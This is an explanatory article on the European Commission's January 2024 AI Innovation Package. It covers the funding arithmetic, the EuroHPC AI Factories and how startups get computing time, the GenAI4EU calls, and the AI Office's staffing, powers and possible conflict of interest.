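# The European Commission's AI Innovation Package of January 2024: AI Factories, GenAI4EU and the AI Office

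## What did the Commission adopt in January 2024, and what did it promise to spend?

On 24 January 2024, the European Commission adopted the AI Innovation Package, a set of measures to help startups and small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) in the European Union build and use artificial intelligence. The main measure was a plan to let them train AI models on the EU's publicly funded supercomputers, at sites called AI Factories. The Commission also created an AI Office within its own departments and launched GenAI4EU, a programme for uses of generative AI (systems that produce text, images, code or other content) in industry and the public sector. The Commission's *Communication on boosting startups and innovation in trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2024) gives the reasoning and the budget. The headline figure of around €4 billion in public and private investment until 2027 comes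 from the Commission's press release of the same day, *Commission launches AI innovation package to support Artificial Intelligence startups and SMEs* (2024).

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, runs spending programmes and publishes policy plans. The Council, in which ministers of the 27 Member States vote, passes laws, in most fields together with the elected European Parliament. A regulation applies directly in every Member State, without national legislation. A Communication is a non-binding document in which the Commission sets out its policy plans. Most of the EU money in the package comes from two programmes that run from 2021 to 2027: Horizon Europe, which funds research and innovation, and the Digital Europe Programme, which helps put digital technology into use.

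A separate body, the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), is responsible for the supercomputers. Through it, the EU, Participating States and private members fund and run shared machines. EuroHPC dates from 2018. Its current founding Regulation, which the Council adopted in 2021, gives it legal personality, a seat in Luxembourg and a lifetime until the end of 2033. According to the European Commission, in January 2024 it had 33 Participating States, including all EU Member States, and eight supercomputers. Three of those ranked in the world's top ten: LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and MareNostrum 5 in Spain.

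### From the September 2023 speech to the package

In her State of the Union address on 13 September 2023, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised an initiative to "open up our high-performance computers to AI start-ups", according to Agence Europe's *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative*. She argued that Europe already led in supercomputing and needed to capitalise on it, according to Sifted's *EU will allow European AI startups to use supercomputers*. Thierry Breton, commissioner for the internal market, gave an initial outline of the plan in *EU leadership in trustworthy AI*, saying the Commission would identify the most promising European AI startups and give them computing time.

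Keeping the promise required a change in the law. EuroHPC could already serve companies, but its founding Regulation allowed only limited commercial use and did not specifically provide for training large AI models. In November 2023 the Commission and EuroHPC committed to widening access for AI startups and SMEs (ERA Portal Austria, 2023). The Commission also opened a first competition, the Large AI Grand Challenge, with supercomputer time among the prizes.

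In December 2023 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The Act places its main requirements on high-risk uses and has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission presented the January package as the other half of the same policy, offering European developers help alongside the rules.

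Some in the industry also saw a tactical motive. Allied for Startups, a startup association, pointed out in *The European Commission's AI Innovation Package* that the Commission had planned the announcement for February but moved it to the day national attachés discussed the latest text of the AI Act, which some governments seemed ready to block. The association asked whether this was a coincidence. The motive is inferred from the timing, and the September speech shows that the core of the plan predated the dispute. According to Science|Business' *The Ecosystem* (2024), startups were broadly positive about the package's contents but had reservations about how fast the Commission could deliver.

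### The Commission's diagnosis

In the Communication, the Commission cited a study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe that found over 600 European startups focused on generative AI. A third of them, roughly 200, were developing their own models and so needed to train them. The Commission saw two obstacles in their way.

Most AI developers train their models on large commercial cloud platforms, which the Commission called expensive, especially for young firms. It offered the EuroHPC supercomputers as an alternative. It claimed that they could cut the time needed to train a large model from a typical six to nine months to a few weeks, and that each startup or research organisation could save up to tens of millions of euros compared with commercial cloud. The Commission gave no source for either figure. Training time depends on the size of the model and the number of processors used, and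 the Communication specifies neither, so the claims are best read as an upper range for firms training very large models.

The other obstacle was a lack of capital. The Commission wrote that more than 90% of the world's venture capital investment in AI went to the United States, and that the worldwide total had grown from €2.7 billion in 2022 to €24 billion in 2023. The footnote links to an OECD series on *generative* AI, so the 90% share probably covers only generative AI. This would also explain why the Commission's document puts worldwide private investment in AI at €16.5 billion for the first quarter of 2023 alone.

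The Commission drew six aims from this picture:

- **Computing:** upgrade EuroHPC's supercomputers for AI and open them to startups and researchers.
- **Data:** speed up the Common European Data Spaces, which are shared pools of data for sectors such as health, mobility and manufacturing.
- **Algorithms:** fund research and development, including a large language model that covers all European languages.
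- **Talent:** train, attract and keep specialists, partly through dedicated master's and doctoral programmes.
- **Uptake:** spread generative AI in industry, with public administrations as lead users.
- **Investment:** draw public and private capital, including venture capital, into AI startups and growing firms.

Only the first of these led to a legislative proposal that day.

### The acts and their legal force

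The Communication itself, COM(2024) 28, created no rights and released no money. Its spending figures are statements of intent that the Commission and the Member States then had to carry out through the relevant programmes.

The plan for AI Factories depended on a second document, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024), which had no effect until the Council adopted it. The European Parliament's *EuroHPC initiative for start-ups to boost European leadership in trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the Council alone legislates on joint undertakings, and must consult the Parliament but need not follow its opinion. The Commission carried out no impact assessment or stakeholder consultation, on the ground that it was only amending an existing regulation. This made the procedure quick. The Parliament gave its opinion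 on 24 April 2024, the Council adopted the amendment in June, and it entered into force on 9 July, according to the European Parliament. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024) added AI Factories as a seventh objective for EuroHPC.

The Commission set up the AI Office by its own Decision, which needed no such procedure. The Decision took effect on 21 February 2024 and placed the Office inside the Commission's directorate-general for digital policy. The Office was to coordinate AI policy and supervise how the AI Act works in practice, including the rules for general-purpose models. Those powers depended on the Act, which was not yet law.

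The Commission also backed two European Digital Infrastructure Consortiums (EDICs). An EDIC is a legal entity through which several Member States pool money and run a digital project that would be hard to manage country by country. The Alliance for Language Technologies (ALT-EDIC) was to collect language data for European models, and CitiVERSE was to build "digital twins", computer simulations that cities can use to test changes to traffic or waste management. Both consortiums had yet to be set up, which the Communication lists as a task for the Member States in 2024.

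The Commission adopted a second Communication the same day, known as AI@EC, on the use of AI in its own administration. Unlike the first, it contains no scheme for startups.

### The funding arithmetic

The Communication breaks the money down by purpose. The totals in the table are the sums of its items.

| Item | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| AI Factories | €2.1 billion | Commission and Member States, through EuroHPC |
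| GenAI4EU | €500 million (estimate) | Horizon Europe and the Digital Europe Programme |
| Support for startups to launch and grow | €100 million | InvestEU |
| ALT-EDIC and CitiVERSE | about €100 million | Member States, with Commission support |
| **Public money** | **€2.8 billion** | |
| Further investment that InvestEU should attract | €1 billion | mainly private investors |
| **Total** | **€3.8 billion** | |

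The Commission described the €2.8 billion of additional public investment as "close to" €3 billion, and its press release rounded the €3.8 billion total to "around €4 billion". Rounding therefore accounts for €200 million of the headline figure. Another quarter of the figure is a forecast based on InvestEU, an EU programme that takes on part of an investment's risk so that other investors will join in. The Commission expected €100 million of this support to bring in €1 billion.

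Some news reports combined these parts. ANSA's *EC launches AI factories to spur development* (2024) reported that the Commission would allocate an estimated €4 billion under Horizon Europe and the Digital Europe Programme, but only the €500 million for GenAI4EU comes wholly from those two programmes. The mistake is understandable, because the press release names the programmes in one sentence and the €4 billion in the next.

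The EU's own share was much smaller than the announced total. The €2.1 billion for AI Factories covers machines, support services, skills and the development of AI microprocessors, and the Communication does not divide it between the EU and the Member States. EuroHPC's general rule is that Participating States at least match what the EU pays. An even split would put the EU's part at €1.05 billion and its part of the whole package at about €1.65 billion, or roughly two-fifths of the announced total, excluding anything it adds to the EDICs.

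### How much of the money was new

In the Communication, the European Commission promised "additional" public investment. In the explanatory memorandum to the EuroHPC proposal, adopted the same day, it wrote that the measures required no additional resources from the EU budget and would rely on "a redeployment of the resources available" to EuroHPC. The two statements are compatible if "additional" means additional for generative AI, since the largest item in the package redirected existing EU money to a new purpose.

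EuroHPC's budget rules also suggest that the EU's money was redeployed rather than new. Article 5 of its founding Regulation, on EUR-Lex, caps the EU's contribution for 2021 to 2027 at €3,081.3 million, and the Council did not change that article in the 2024 amendment. The same article lets the EU add funds above the cap, so the unchanged cap would not be enough evidence without the Commission's own statement about redeployment. The Participating States' half was not a new obligation either, because the 2021 Regulation already required them to contribute on the same scale as the EU.

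The EU's maximum contribution and the matching national money total about €6.2 billion, and the €2.1 billion for AI Factories is about a third of that. The founding Regulation also calls for at least €900 million from EuroHPC's private members, which explains why the European Processor Initiative puts EuroHPC's budget at around €7 billion. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025) concedes that EuroHPC could not realistically reach the €900 million under its existing funding model, in which national governments match the EU's money and private members do not.

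According to the same 2025 document, EuroHPC committed 72% of its operational budget in 2024, down from 83%. The European Commission attributed the fall mainly to the AI amendment, which required EuroHPC to reorder its work programme for the year, reassess its funding sources and postpone some planned activities to 2025–2027.

The smaller items are harder to classify. The €500 million for GenAI4EU directs existing programmes towards generative AI, and the Communication announces no increase in either programme's budget. The same is true of the €100 million through InvestEU. National contributions to the two EDICs are the most likely source of new public money, but the Commission did not say whether governments had already set those sums aside.

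EuroHPC's ceiling rose later, for other purposes. In July 2025 the Commission proposed an increase to help pay for quantum technology and AI gigafactories, which are much larger computing sites with mostly private finance. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which the Council of the European Union adopted in January 2026, went somewhat further than the proposal. The Connecting Europe Facility in the table is the EU's programme for cross-border infrastructure.

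| Maximum EU contribution, € million | 2021 Regulation, unchanged in 2024 | Commission proposal, July 2025 | Regulation of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Europe | 900 | 1,660 | 1,660 |
| Digital Europe Programme | 1,981.3 | 2,012.3 | 2,142.3 |
| Connecting Europe Facility | 200 | 300 | 320 |
| **Total** | **3,081.3** | **3,972.3** | **4,122.3** |

The new ceiling of €4.12 billion is the most that the EU may pay into EuroHPC for all its activities over seven years. It is unrelated to the "around €4 billion" of January 2024, which combines EU, national and private money for one package.

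The increase of €1,041 million was again largely a transfer. The European Commission stated that its proposed €891 million would not raise the total the EU had programmed for the single market, innovation and digital policy. Of this, €760 million was to come from Horizon Europe, including €305 million from its research on digital technology, industry and space, €100 million from climate, energy and mobility, and €44 million from health. Another €100 million was to come from digital networks under the Connecting Europe Facility, and €31 million from the EU's cybersecurity centre. The Council then added €150 million to the ceiling, €130 million of it from the Digital Europe Programme, and made the whole increase subject to budgetary availability.

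## How does an AI Factory work, and how does a startup get computing time?

The legal basis for the AI Factories is Council Regulation (EU) 2024/1732, an amendment the Council adopted on 17 June 2024. On the day it took effect, the EuroHPC joint undertaking announced that it could now buy supercomputers designed for AI and upgrade some of its existing ones (EuroHPC JU, 2024). Buying them has taken much longer than passing the law, so EuroHPC opened the scheme to startups in April 2025 on its older supercomputers. Many of the purpose-built ones were still to come at the end of 2026.

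### What the Regulation requires

Article 2 defines an AI Factory as an organisation, at one or more sites, that provides supercomputing for AI as a service. It must have an AI-optimised supercomputer, designed primarily for training large general-purpose models and for new AI applications, or a part of a supercomputer reserved for AI. It also needs an associated data centre, dedicated access arrangements, support services and specialists to help people use the machine. According to the European Parliament, the host of a new AI-optimised supercomputer must create a one-stop shop where startups, SMEs and scientists can access these services.

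A computing centre can become an AI Factory with a new machine or with one it already hosts. If it wants a new one, EuroHPC assesses its link to a data centre, its plans and experience in supporting AI users, its cooperation with other factories and its ability to train specialists. A centre that already hosts a EuroHPC supercomputer can apply with it if it can show that the machine is powerful enough to train large general-purpose models. EuroHPC's Governing Board chooses in both cases. EuroHPC JU's *Documents* page lists two Board decisions from March 2025, one on centres that would receive a new or upgraded machine and one on existing hosts.

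EuroHPC buys and owns each new AI-optimised supercomputer. The EU pays up to 50% of the purchase price and up to 50% of the running costs, including support services, and the host's Participating States cover the rest. For HammerHAI, an AI Factory in Stuttgart, the budget for buying, installing and maintaining the machine is €55 million. Half comes from the Digital Europe Programme through EuroHPC and half from the German federal government and the state of Baden-Württemberg, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). EuroHPC may transfer a machine to the host no earlier than five years after it passes its acceptance test, and the host then pays its residual value.

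The funding also determines who controls the computing time. The EU's share of access time is proportional to its share of the machine's total cost, and Article 17 caps it at 50%. EuroHPC allocates that share to users from across Europe. The Participating States allocate the remainder under their own rules, so a company may have two ways to get time on the same machine. In Austria, for instance, national funding agencies set the eligibility criteria and companies apply through a separate national platform, according to Stoehr's *AIF User Journey*.

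Article 16 also limits access to proposals to develop "trustworthy and ethical" AI in line with EU values. The Regulation defines neither adjective. For the smallest allocations, the check can hardly be thorough, because EuroHPC completes the whole evaluation, including both the eligibility check and the technical assessment, within two working days, according to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025).

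### Nineteen factories and thirteen Antennas

EuroHPC chose the sites through a rolling call with a first deadline on 4 November 2024 and further deadlines every three months until the end of 2025. According to the news site EUbusiness, the EU's contribution to the call was close to €1 billion, from the Digital Europe Programme and Horizon Europe.

EuroHPC selected the first seven sites in December 2024. Finland, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and Sweden would each get a new AI-optimised supercomputer, and Spain would upgrade MareNostrum 5. Greece would build its factory around Daedalus, a supercomputer EuroHPC was already buying. Data Center Dynamics reported a combined EU and national investment of €1.5 billion in the seven sites.

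EuroHPC selected six more sites in March 2025, in Austria, Bulgaria, France, Germany, Poland and Slovenia, and another six in October 2025, in Czechia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain (EuroHPC JU, 2025). Germany, Poland and Spain have two each, so the 19 factories are in 16 Member States. Many specialise. For example, the second Spanish factory focuses on human, animal and environmental health, and the Dutch one on work with sensitive data such as medical records.

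Countries without a factory could apply for an AI Factory Antenna, a national support centre that gives local users remote access to an AI Factory's supercomputer. *AI Factories Update* (Axner, 2026) describes the Antennas as a way to extend the network without buying a supercomputer every time. According to Ideal-ist, an information service on EU research funding, applicants needed an agreement with an established AI Factory and could also buy a small amount of computing equipment for fine-tuning and testing.

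EuroHPC selected 13 Antennas, seven in Member States (Belgium, Cyprus, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Malta and Slovakia) and six in partner countries (Iceland, Moldova, North Macedonia, Serbia, Switzerland and the United Kingdom), according to the European Commission's *EU announces AI Factories Antennas across Member States and partner countries* (2025). Croatia, Denmark, Estonia and Portugal are the only Member States that host neither a factory nor an Antenna, but their companies can still apply for the EU's share of computing time.

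*AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (Pelegrin, 2026), an official source, reports that the 19 factories and 13 Antennas have mobilised €2.6 billion. If €1.5 billion of this belongs to the first seven factories, about €1.1 billion remains for the other twelve and all the Antennas. That averages more than €200 million for each of the first seven factories and at most about €90 million for each later one. The gap is probably partly because the French factory and the second German one rely on large supercomputers that EuroHPC had planned separately.

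The other total, around €10 billion, covers all investment in supercomputing infrastructure and AI Factories from 2021 to 2027. It includes general scientific machines that EuroHPC ordered before AI Factories existed. It presumably also includes the €2.6 billion, so adding the two totals would probably count that money twice. The €10 billion figure is rough, since EuroHPC used it in June 2025, when there were 13 factories, and Pelegrin repeated it in March 2026, when there were 19.

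### Applying for computing time

A startup that wants part of the EU's share of computing time applies online to EuroHPC under a track called AI for Industrial Innovation. According to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* page, only companies may use this track, while universities and public bodies apply under a separate one for science. The company must be in an EU Member State or a country associated with certain EU funding programmes. For supercomputers that EuroHPC acquired before 2020, the associated countries include the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Israel and Türkiye.

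Computing time is free for SMEs, including startups, that use it for AI innovation. Larger companies can buy time on a pay-per-use basis, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*. In return for free access, users agree to acknowledge EuroHPC in publications, contribute to its events and submit a report when the allocation ends.

The track has three access modes, which differ mainly in the size of their allocations. EuroHPC measures these in GPU hours (one hour on one graphics processor). Most of the conditions in the table come from Wood's *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*. The upper limit and selection criteria for Large Scale come from *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025) by IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre.

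| | Playground | Fast Lane | Large Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended for | newcomers and small tests | firms familiar with supercomputers | training and running large models |
| GPU hours | 5,000, fixed | 10,000 to 50,000 | more than 50,000, up to 2.4 million |
| Duration | 1, 2 or 3 months | 1, 2 or 3 months | 3, 6 or 12 months |
| Selection | first come, first served, after a technical check | first come, first served, after a technical check | expert panel judges innovation and impact |
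| Stated waiting time | 2 working days | 4 working days | 10 working days after a cut-off date |

A startup new to supercomputers would normally begin with Playground. It can submit a short application at any time, naming one supercomputer. Staff at the AI Factory that hosts the machine then help the startup set up its software. If the tests go well, the startup can apply for Fast Lane, which also limits each applicant to one system, according to EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*.

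Large Scale access is competitive. EuroHPC sets two cut-off dates a month and evaluates the applications received by each date together. An applicant who just misses a cut-off waits about two weeks for the next one and another two for the decision, so the longest wait should be around a month. EuroHPC's peer review for large scientific projects on its supercomputers, by comparison, takes four to six months. Under EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025), companies with an award from the European Innovation Council's Accelerator challenges, an EU funding scheme for startups, skip the evaluation and have priority.

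### What the allocations amount to

A full Fast Lane allocation of 50,000 GPU hours can run about 23 GPUs around the clock for three months (50,000 ÷ 2,190 hours), or 68 for one month. A Playground allocation can run two GPUs continuously for three months, which is enough to test software or adapt a small model. At the top of the range, 2.4 million GPU hours over a year can run about 274 GPUs continuously.

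Two ceilings limit the total computing time the industrial track can offer. The EU holds at most 50% of a machine's access time, and in 2025 EuroHPC set aside up to 30% of its overall share for industrial innovation and up to 25% for AI in science. If the 30% applied evenly to every machine, the industrial track would get at most 15% of each machine's time (0.5 × 0.3), not counting any time national authorities give companies from their own share.

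The 50% ceiling is set by law, but the 30% figure is EuroHPC policy and easier to change. Wood and EuroHPC's June 2025 presentation both give the 30% figure, but Pelegrin, in March 2026, lists the same three access modes without percentages, so the figure is confirmed only for 2025. EuroHPC set it when the machines on offer were general supercomputers with many scientific users. The Regulation reserves the new AI-optimised machines primarily for AI, which would be a reason to give companies a larger share of them.

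The 15% matters most for companies that want to train a large model quickly. In January 2026, before JUPITER in Germany entered full service, EuroHPC's operational systems had 30,324 GPUs, according to Axner. Fifteen percent of that is about 4,500. The Commission had promised in 2024 that its supercomputers could cut training from many months to a few weeks. To use 2.4 million GPU hours in four weeks, one company would need about 3,600 GPUs at once, nearly four-fifths of what the industrial track could then offer across all the machines. A few such projects a year might be possible, but the older systems could not have supported many at the same time.

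Since January 2026, Participating States have been able to add to the EU's share of computing time. According to the recitals of Council Regulation 2026/150, they may give EuroHPC unused time on their AI Factories, primarily for startups and SMEs. This time does not count towards a country's financial contribution, so governments have little material incentive to offer it.

### Which machines were running by late 2026

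As of June 2025, EuroHPC's original timetable was for the factories to become operational in 2025 and 2026. The five new supercomputers from the first round were due by the end of 2026. In October 2025, EuroHPC planned to deploy the six newest factories during 2026 as well.

Most of the factories from the first two rounds could open without waiting for a new machine. In January 2026, according to Axner, six were temporarily offering older EuroHPC systems: those in Spain (Barcelona), Italy, Finland, Luxembourg, Bulgaria and Slovenia. HammerHAI had been offering its partners' computers since April 2025, along with training courses, advice and access to ready-made language models. EuroHPC therefore met the target at many sites, if the target is measured by services.

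The hardware is further behind. Three factories rely on supercomputers that EuroHPC had planned before it selected any AI Factory sites:

- **JUPITER**, in Jülich, Germany, is running. It ranked fifth in the world in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).
- **Daedalus**, in Greece, had its inauguration on 19 October 2026, as EuroHPC JU (2026) announced. Users were to get access gradually from December, according to EconoTimes' *Greece Inaugurates Daedalus Supercomputer, Plans December Access* (2026).
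- **Alice Recoque**, in France, is due in 2027.

The other 16 factories depend on 15 new AI-optimised supercomputers and the upgrade of MareNostrum 5. EuroHPC signed the HammerHAI contract on 16 March 2026, eleven months after launching the tender and more than a year after selecting the site. The remaining entries in the table come from the Governing Board decisions listed in EuroHPC JU's *Documents* for the spring and its *Documents* for August and November. Their dates are publication dates, so the Board may have decided somewhat earlier.

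| AI Factory | Site selected | Step towards the new machine |
|---|---|---|
| HammerHAI, Germany | December 2024 | contract signed, March 2026 |
| Barcelona, Spain (upgrade) | December 2024 | supplier approved, March 2026 |
| MIMER, Sweden | December 2024 | supplier approved, April 2026 |
| IT4LIA, Italy | December 2024 | supplier approved, April 2026 |
| LUMI, Finland | December 2024 | supplier approved, August 2026 |
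| BRAIN++, Bulgaria | March 2025 | launch of tender approved, March 2026 |
| PIAST, Poland | March 2025 | launch of tender approved, November 2026 |

HammerHAI is the new machine most likely to have met the 2026 deadline. When EuroHPC signed the contract, it scheduled delivery for the second quarter of 2026 and expected the machine to be operating in the second half of the year.

LUMI-AI, the Finnish machine, will almost certainly miss the deadline, because the order came only four months before it. It is a far larger purchase, at €388 million, shared by EuroHPC and six countries. The supplier is Bull, which the French state owns, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*. LUMI-AI should have about ten times the AI performance of the present LUMI, according to IT4Innovations' *Czech Republic Gains Access to One of Europe’s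 Most Powerful Supercomputers* (2026), so its delay holds back a large part of the planned capacity.

The process can take a long time even before a supplier is chosen. In Poland, EuroHPC selected the PIAST site in March 2025 and published the approval to launch a tender 20 months later. If the purchase then takes as long as HammerHAI's, the contract would follow in late 2027.

Two other machines that started up in 2026 are separate from the missing ones. Sweden inaugurated Arrhenius in September, which EuroHPC JU (2026) describes as a mid-range supercomputer. It is not the AI system on order for MIMER. In Italy, the LISA upgrade extended the Leonardo supercomputer. The Italian factory can offer LISA to its users while it waits for its own machine.

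## What became of GenAI4EU, the AI Office and the other promises?

GenAI4EU and the AI Office did not have to wait for a new supercomputer, because GenAI4EU could draw on existing funding programmes and the Commission could staff the AI Office largely from its own departments. GenAI4EU's planned budget is now larger than the one the Commission announced in 2024, but it is too early to say what most of the money has achieved. The AI Office has become a regulator with powers over the developers of the most capable AI models. In December 2026 the Commission was reportedly preparing formal investigations of two of these developers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

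### What GenAI4EU was designed to do

GenAI4EU awards money through funding calls, in which companies, universities and public bodies compete for grants on a topic the Commission sets. It covers the public sector and the 14 "industrial ecosystems" of the EU's industrial strategy, which are broad groups of related industries such as agri-food or mobility.

GenAI4EU was mainly meant to bring AI startups together with organisations that would use their products. In its January 2024 Communication, the European Commission cited Heidelberg, where a German startup developed a chatbot that helps residents apply for an identity card or a driving licence. The Commission wanted projects in each area to benefit from the AI Factories and the Common European Data Spaces.

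The Communication also said that the AI Office would monitor progress through "concrete implementation targets". The Commission lists no such targets on its GenAI4EU page or its AI Office page. The closest is a general aim, with no figure or date, to raise the share of EU companies that use AI, which the Commission puts at 13.5%. The Office may have set targets internally or in another document, but without them on the programme's main page, outsiders cannot easily judge whether GenAI4EU is on track.

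### From €500 million to nearly €700 million

The Commission listed GenAI4EU among its tasks for 2024, but the earliest calls in what it describes as the "first wave" opened on 15 April 2025, almost 15 months after the package. The table shows a selection of the calls. The dates come from the European Commission, and the three industries in the second row come from its *Online info day on challenge-driven GenAI4EU booster call under Horizon Europe* (2025).

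| Area | Purpose of the call | Programme | Open for applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | generative AI in biomedical research | Horizon Europe | 22 May to 16 September 2025 |
| Telecoms, aerospace, pharmaceuticals | a "booster" for generative AI in three industries | Horizon Europe | 10 June to 2 October 2025 |
| Startups | "European champions" in generative AI | European Innovation Council | until 1 October 2025 |
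| Energy | a "digital spine" for the EU energy system | Horizon Europe | 16 September 2025 to 17 February 2026 |
| Public sector | generative AI for public administrations (second call) | Digital Europe Programme | 4 November 2025 to 3 March 2026 |

The Commission plans "close to €700 million" for GenAI4EU, about 40% more than its 2024 estimate of €500 million. This is money planned for calls, and the Commission does not say how much it has awarded. The figure probably dates from before September 2025, because the same text describes a deadline that month as upcoming. The Commission intends to include generative AI in further calls for 2026 and 2027, so the total may have risen since.

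How much of this money pays for generative AI is less certain. The Commission lists more than 30 calls and says they all contribute to GenAI4EU, but over a third of the titles do not mention AI. One of these calls is about wireless charging for cars and vans, and another is about inland waterway transport. Projects under these calls may well use generative AI, but the titles suggest it is not always the main purpose. If the €700 million includes the full budgets of such calls, it overstates the money going to generative AI.

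### One call in detail

The health call in the table, one of the larger opportunities, offers between €15 million and €17 million for research that uses several kinds of data, such as medical images, text and genetic sequences. The research aims to make generative AI more useful in biomedical research, including for predicting disease and tailoring treatment to individual patients. A €16 million grant would take up about 2% of the whole GenAI4EU budget.

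The Commission's page does not list the winning partners or any results. Applications closed in September 2025 and the Commission then had to evaluate them, so a funded project could have been running for about a year at most by December 2026. That is very little time for medical research, so the lack of reported results is weak evidence about the project's quality.

The Large AI Grand Challenge, which the Commission launched before the package, awarded a total of €1 million and 8 million GPU hours to four developers of large AI models. The Commission describes GenAI4EU as building on this scheme and on OpenEuroLLM, a project to develop open-source language models in many European languages. OpenEuroLLM receives money from the Digital Europe Programme, the programme named in the Communication as the source of support for such a model.

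### The Apply AI Strategy

In October 2025 the Commission placed GenAI4EU within the broader Apply AI Strategy, which covers all kinds of AI and aims to increase its use across the economy, particularly among SMEs. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page, the Apply AI Alliance is a forum for AI providers, industry, universities and the public sector. An AI Observatory is to track trends and assess AI's effect in specific sectors. The Observatory could provide some of the monitoring the Commission promised for GenAI4EU, though tracking sector trends is different from checking a programme against targets.

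The strategy has led to dozens of funding calls worth up to €1 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* (2026), which summarises a Commission progress report. This sum overlaps with GenAI4EU's €700 million, because the GenAI4EU list includes calls with "Apply AI" in their titles, such as the second one for public administrations.

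On 15 January 2026 the Commission opened two further calls under Horizon Europe, worth €307.3 million, according to EEAS's *UK businesses and academia eligible for new EU funding on AI*. Of this, €221.8 million was for AI and data services, including work that supports the Apply AI Strategy. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's Special Envoy for Industrial AI since June 2026, is preparing a blueprint for an Industrial AI Strategy, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

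### Language data, digital cities and venture capital

The two European Digital Infrastructure Consortiums, ALT-EDIC for language data and CitiVERSE for digital twins of cities, were set up in February 2024. ALT-EDIC's work matters most for languages with few digital texts. CitiVERSE could help a city estimate, for instance, how a change in traffic would affect air quality.

It is much harder to tell what the two consortia have delivered. The Brussels Times' summary of the Commission's progress report covers computing, data, skills and the use of AI, but mentions neither of them. The results of the €100 million through InvestEU are also hard to judge. The Commission planned to channel this money through venture capital funds that would invest in growing companies, and expected it to attract €1 billion. To check whether it did, we would need to know how much the funds raised and how much of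 that investors would have put into AI anyway. The summary gives neither figure.

### One office with two jobs

The AI Office is part of the Commission, not a separate agency. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) makes it subject to the annual management plan of the directorate-general for digital policy. The Office tests general-purpose models and investigates possible breaches of the rules on them. It helps to prepare the resulting decisions, but the Commission itself takes them.

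Under the Decision, the Office both supervises and promotes AI. Its supervisory work includes developing ways to evaluate general-purpose models, watching for unforeseen risks, collecting complaints and investigating. It also helps speed up the development and use of trustworthy AI, works with startups and contributes to the EU's competitiveness. The Office's operating costs come from the AI section of the Digital Europe Programme, which also funds GenAI4EU calls such as those for public administrations.

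This arrangement creates a potential conflict of interest. If the Commission judges the Office by how many European firms develop and use AI, the Office has a reason to be lenient with those firms or stricter with their foreign competitors. It could also have to supervise models that EU programmes helped to pay for.

*The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, describes the Commission as a political body with its own goals in technology and trade. It warns that the Commission might go easy on American companies for fear of US retaliation, as it did in 2021 when it suspended work on a digital levy under US pressure. The Commission might also penalise them unfairly, in the belief that this would make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. The paper argues that the AI Act's concept of "systemic risk" is still so vague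 that it could be used politically. It acknowledges that there was no evidence so far of the Commission enforcing its digital rules incorrectly, though in March 2026 the Commission could not yet enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

The Commission's case for joining the roles starts from the Decision's "twin objective" of promoting AI and addressing its risks. The Commission argues that clear rules create trust, and that people and businesses are more likely to adopt AI they trust. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, made the same argument in autumn 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The Decision also stresses the need to build up EU-level expertise, which both roles require.

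The argument from trust supports having rules and enforcing them, but a separate regulator could do that too. The argument from expertise is stronger, because few people can test the most advanced models and two bodies would have to compete to hire them.

Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, compared enforcing the Act inside the Commission, through an arm's-length agency, or through a mixture of the two. They preferred the mixture, in which a Commission department would share enforcement with one or more agencies. Bruegel recommended an independent agency for the EU's law on online platforms but found one unsuitable for the AI Act for now, because it thought such an agency was unlikely to be both more effective and legally and technically feasible.

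### Staff and powers

The Commission planned an AI Office of 140 people in five units and expected it to be operating from 16 June 2024 (Bonini, 2024, *The Office for Artificial Intelligence of the European Union is born*). A year later the Office had just over 100 staff. It reached the planned size only in 2026, when Virkkunen told the European Parliament that it had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI Safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Two of its six current units, AI Safety and Regulation and Compliance, deal mainly with the rules, while the other four work on research, innovation, health and uses that benefit society.

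Low funding may have slowed the hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the Office's funding at €46.5 million, less than half of what the UK's AI Security Institute started with, and found that at least two of the Office's staff had left for the UK institute in 2025. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had argued that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 people. On 31 July 2026 the Commission announced 38 more staff to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). If all 38 are additional to the earlier figure, the Office will have close to 180 people in total, fewer than Voss wanted for those two units.

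The announcement came two days before the Office's powers took effect. Developers of general-purpose models have had to follow the AI Act's rules since August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise violations for the first year. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can also classify smaller models this way. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

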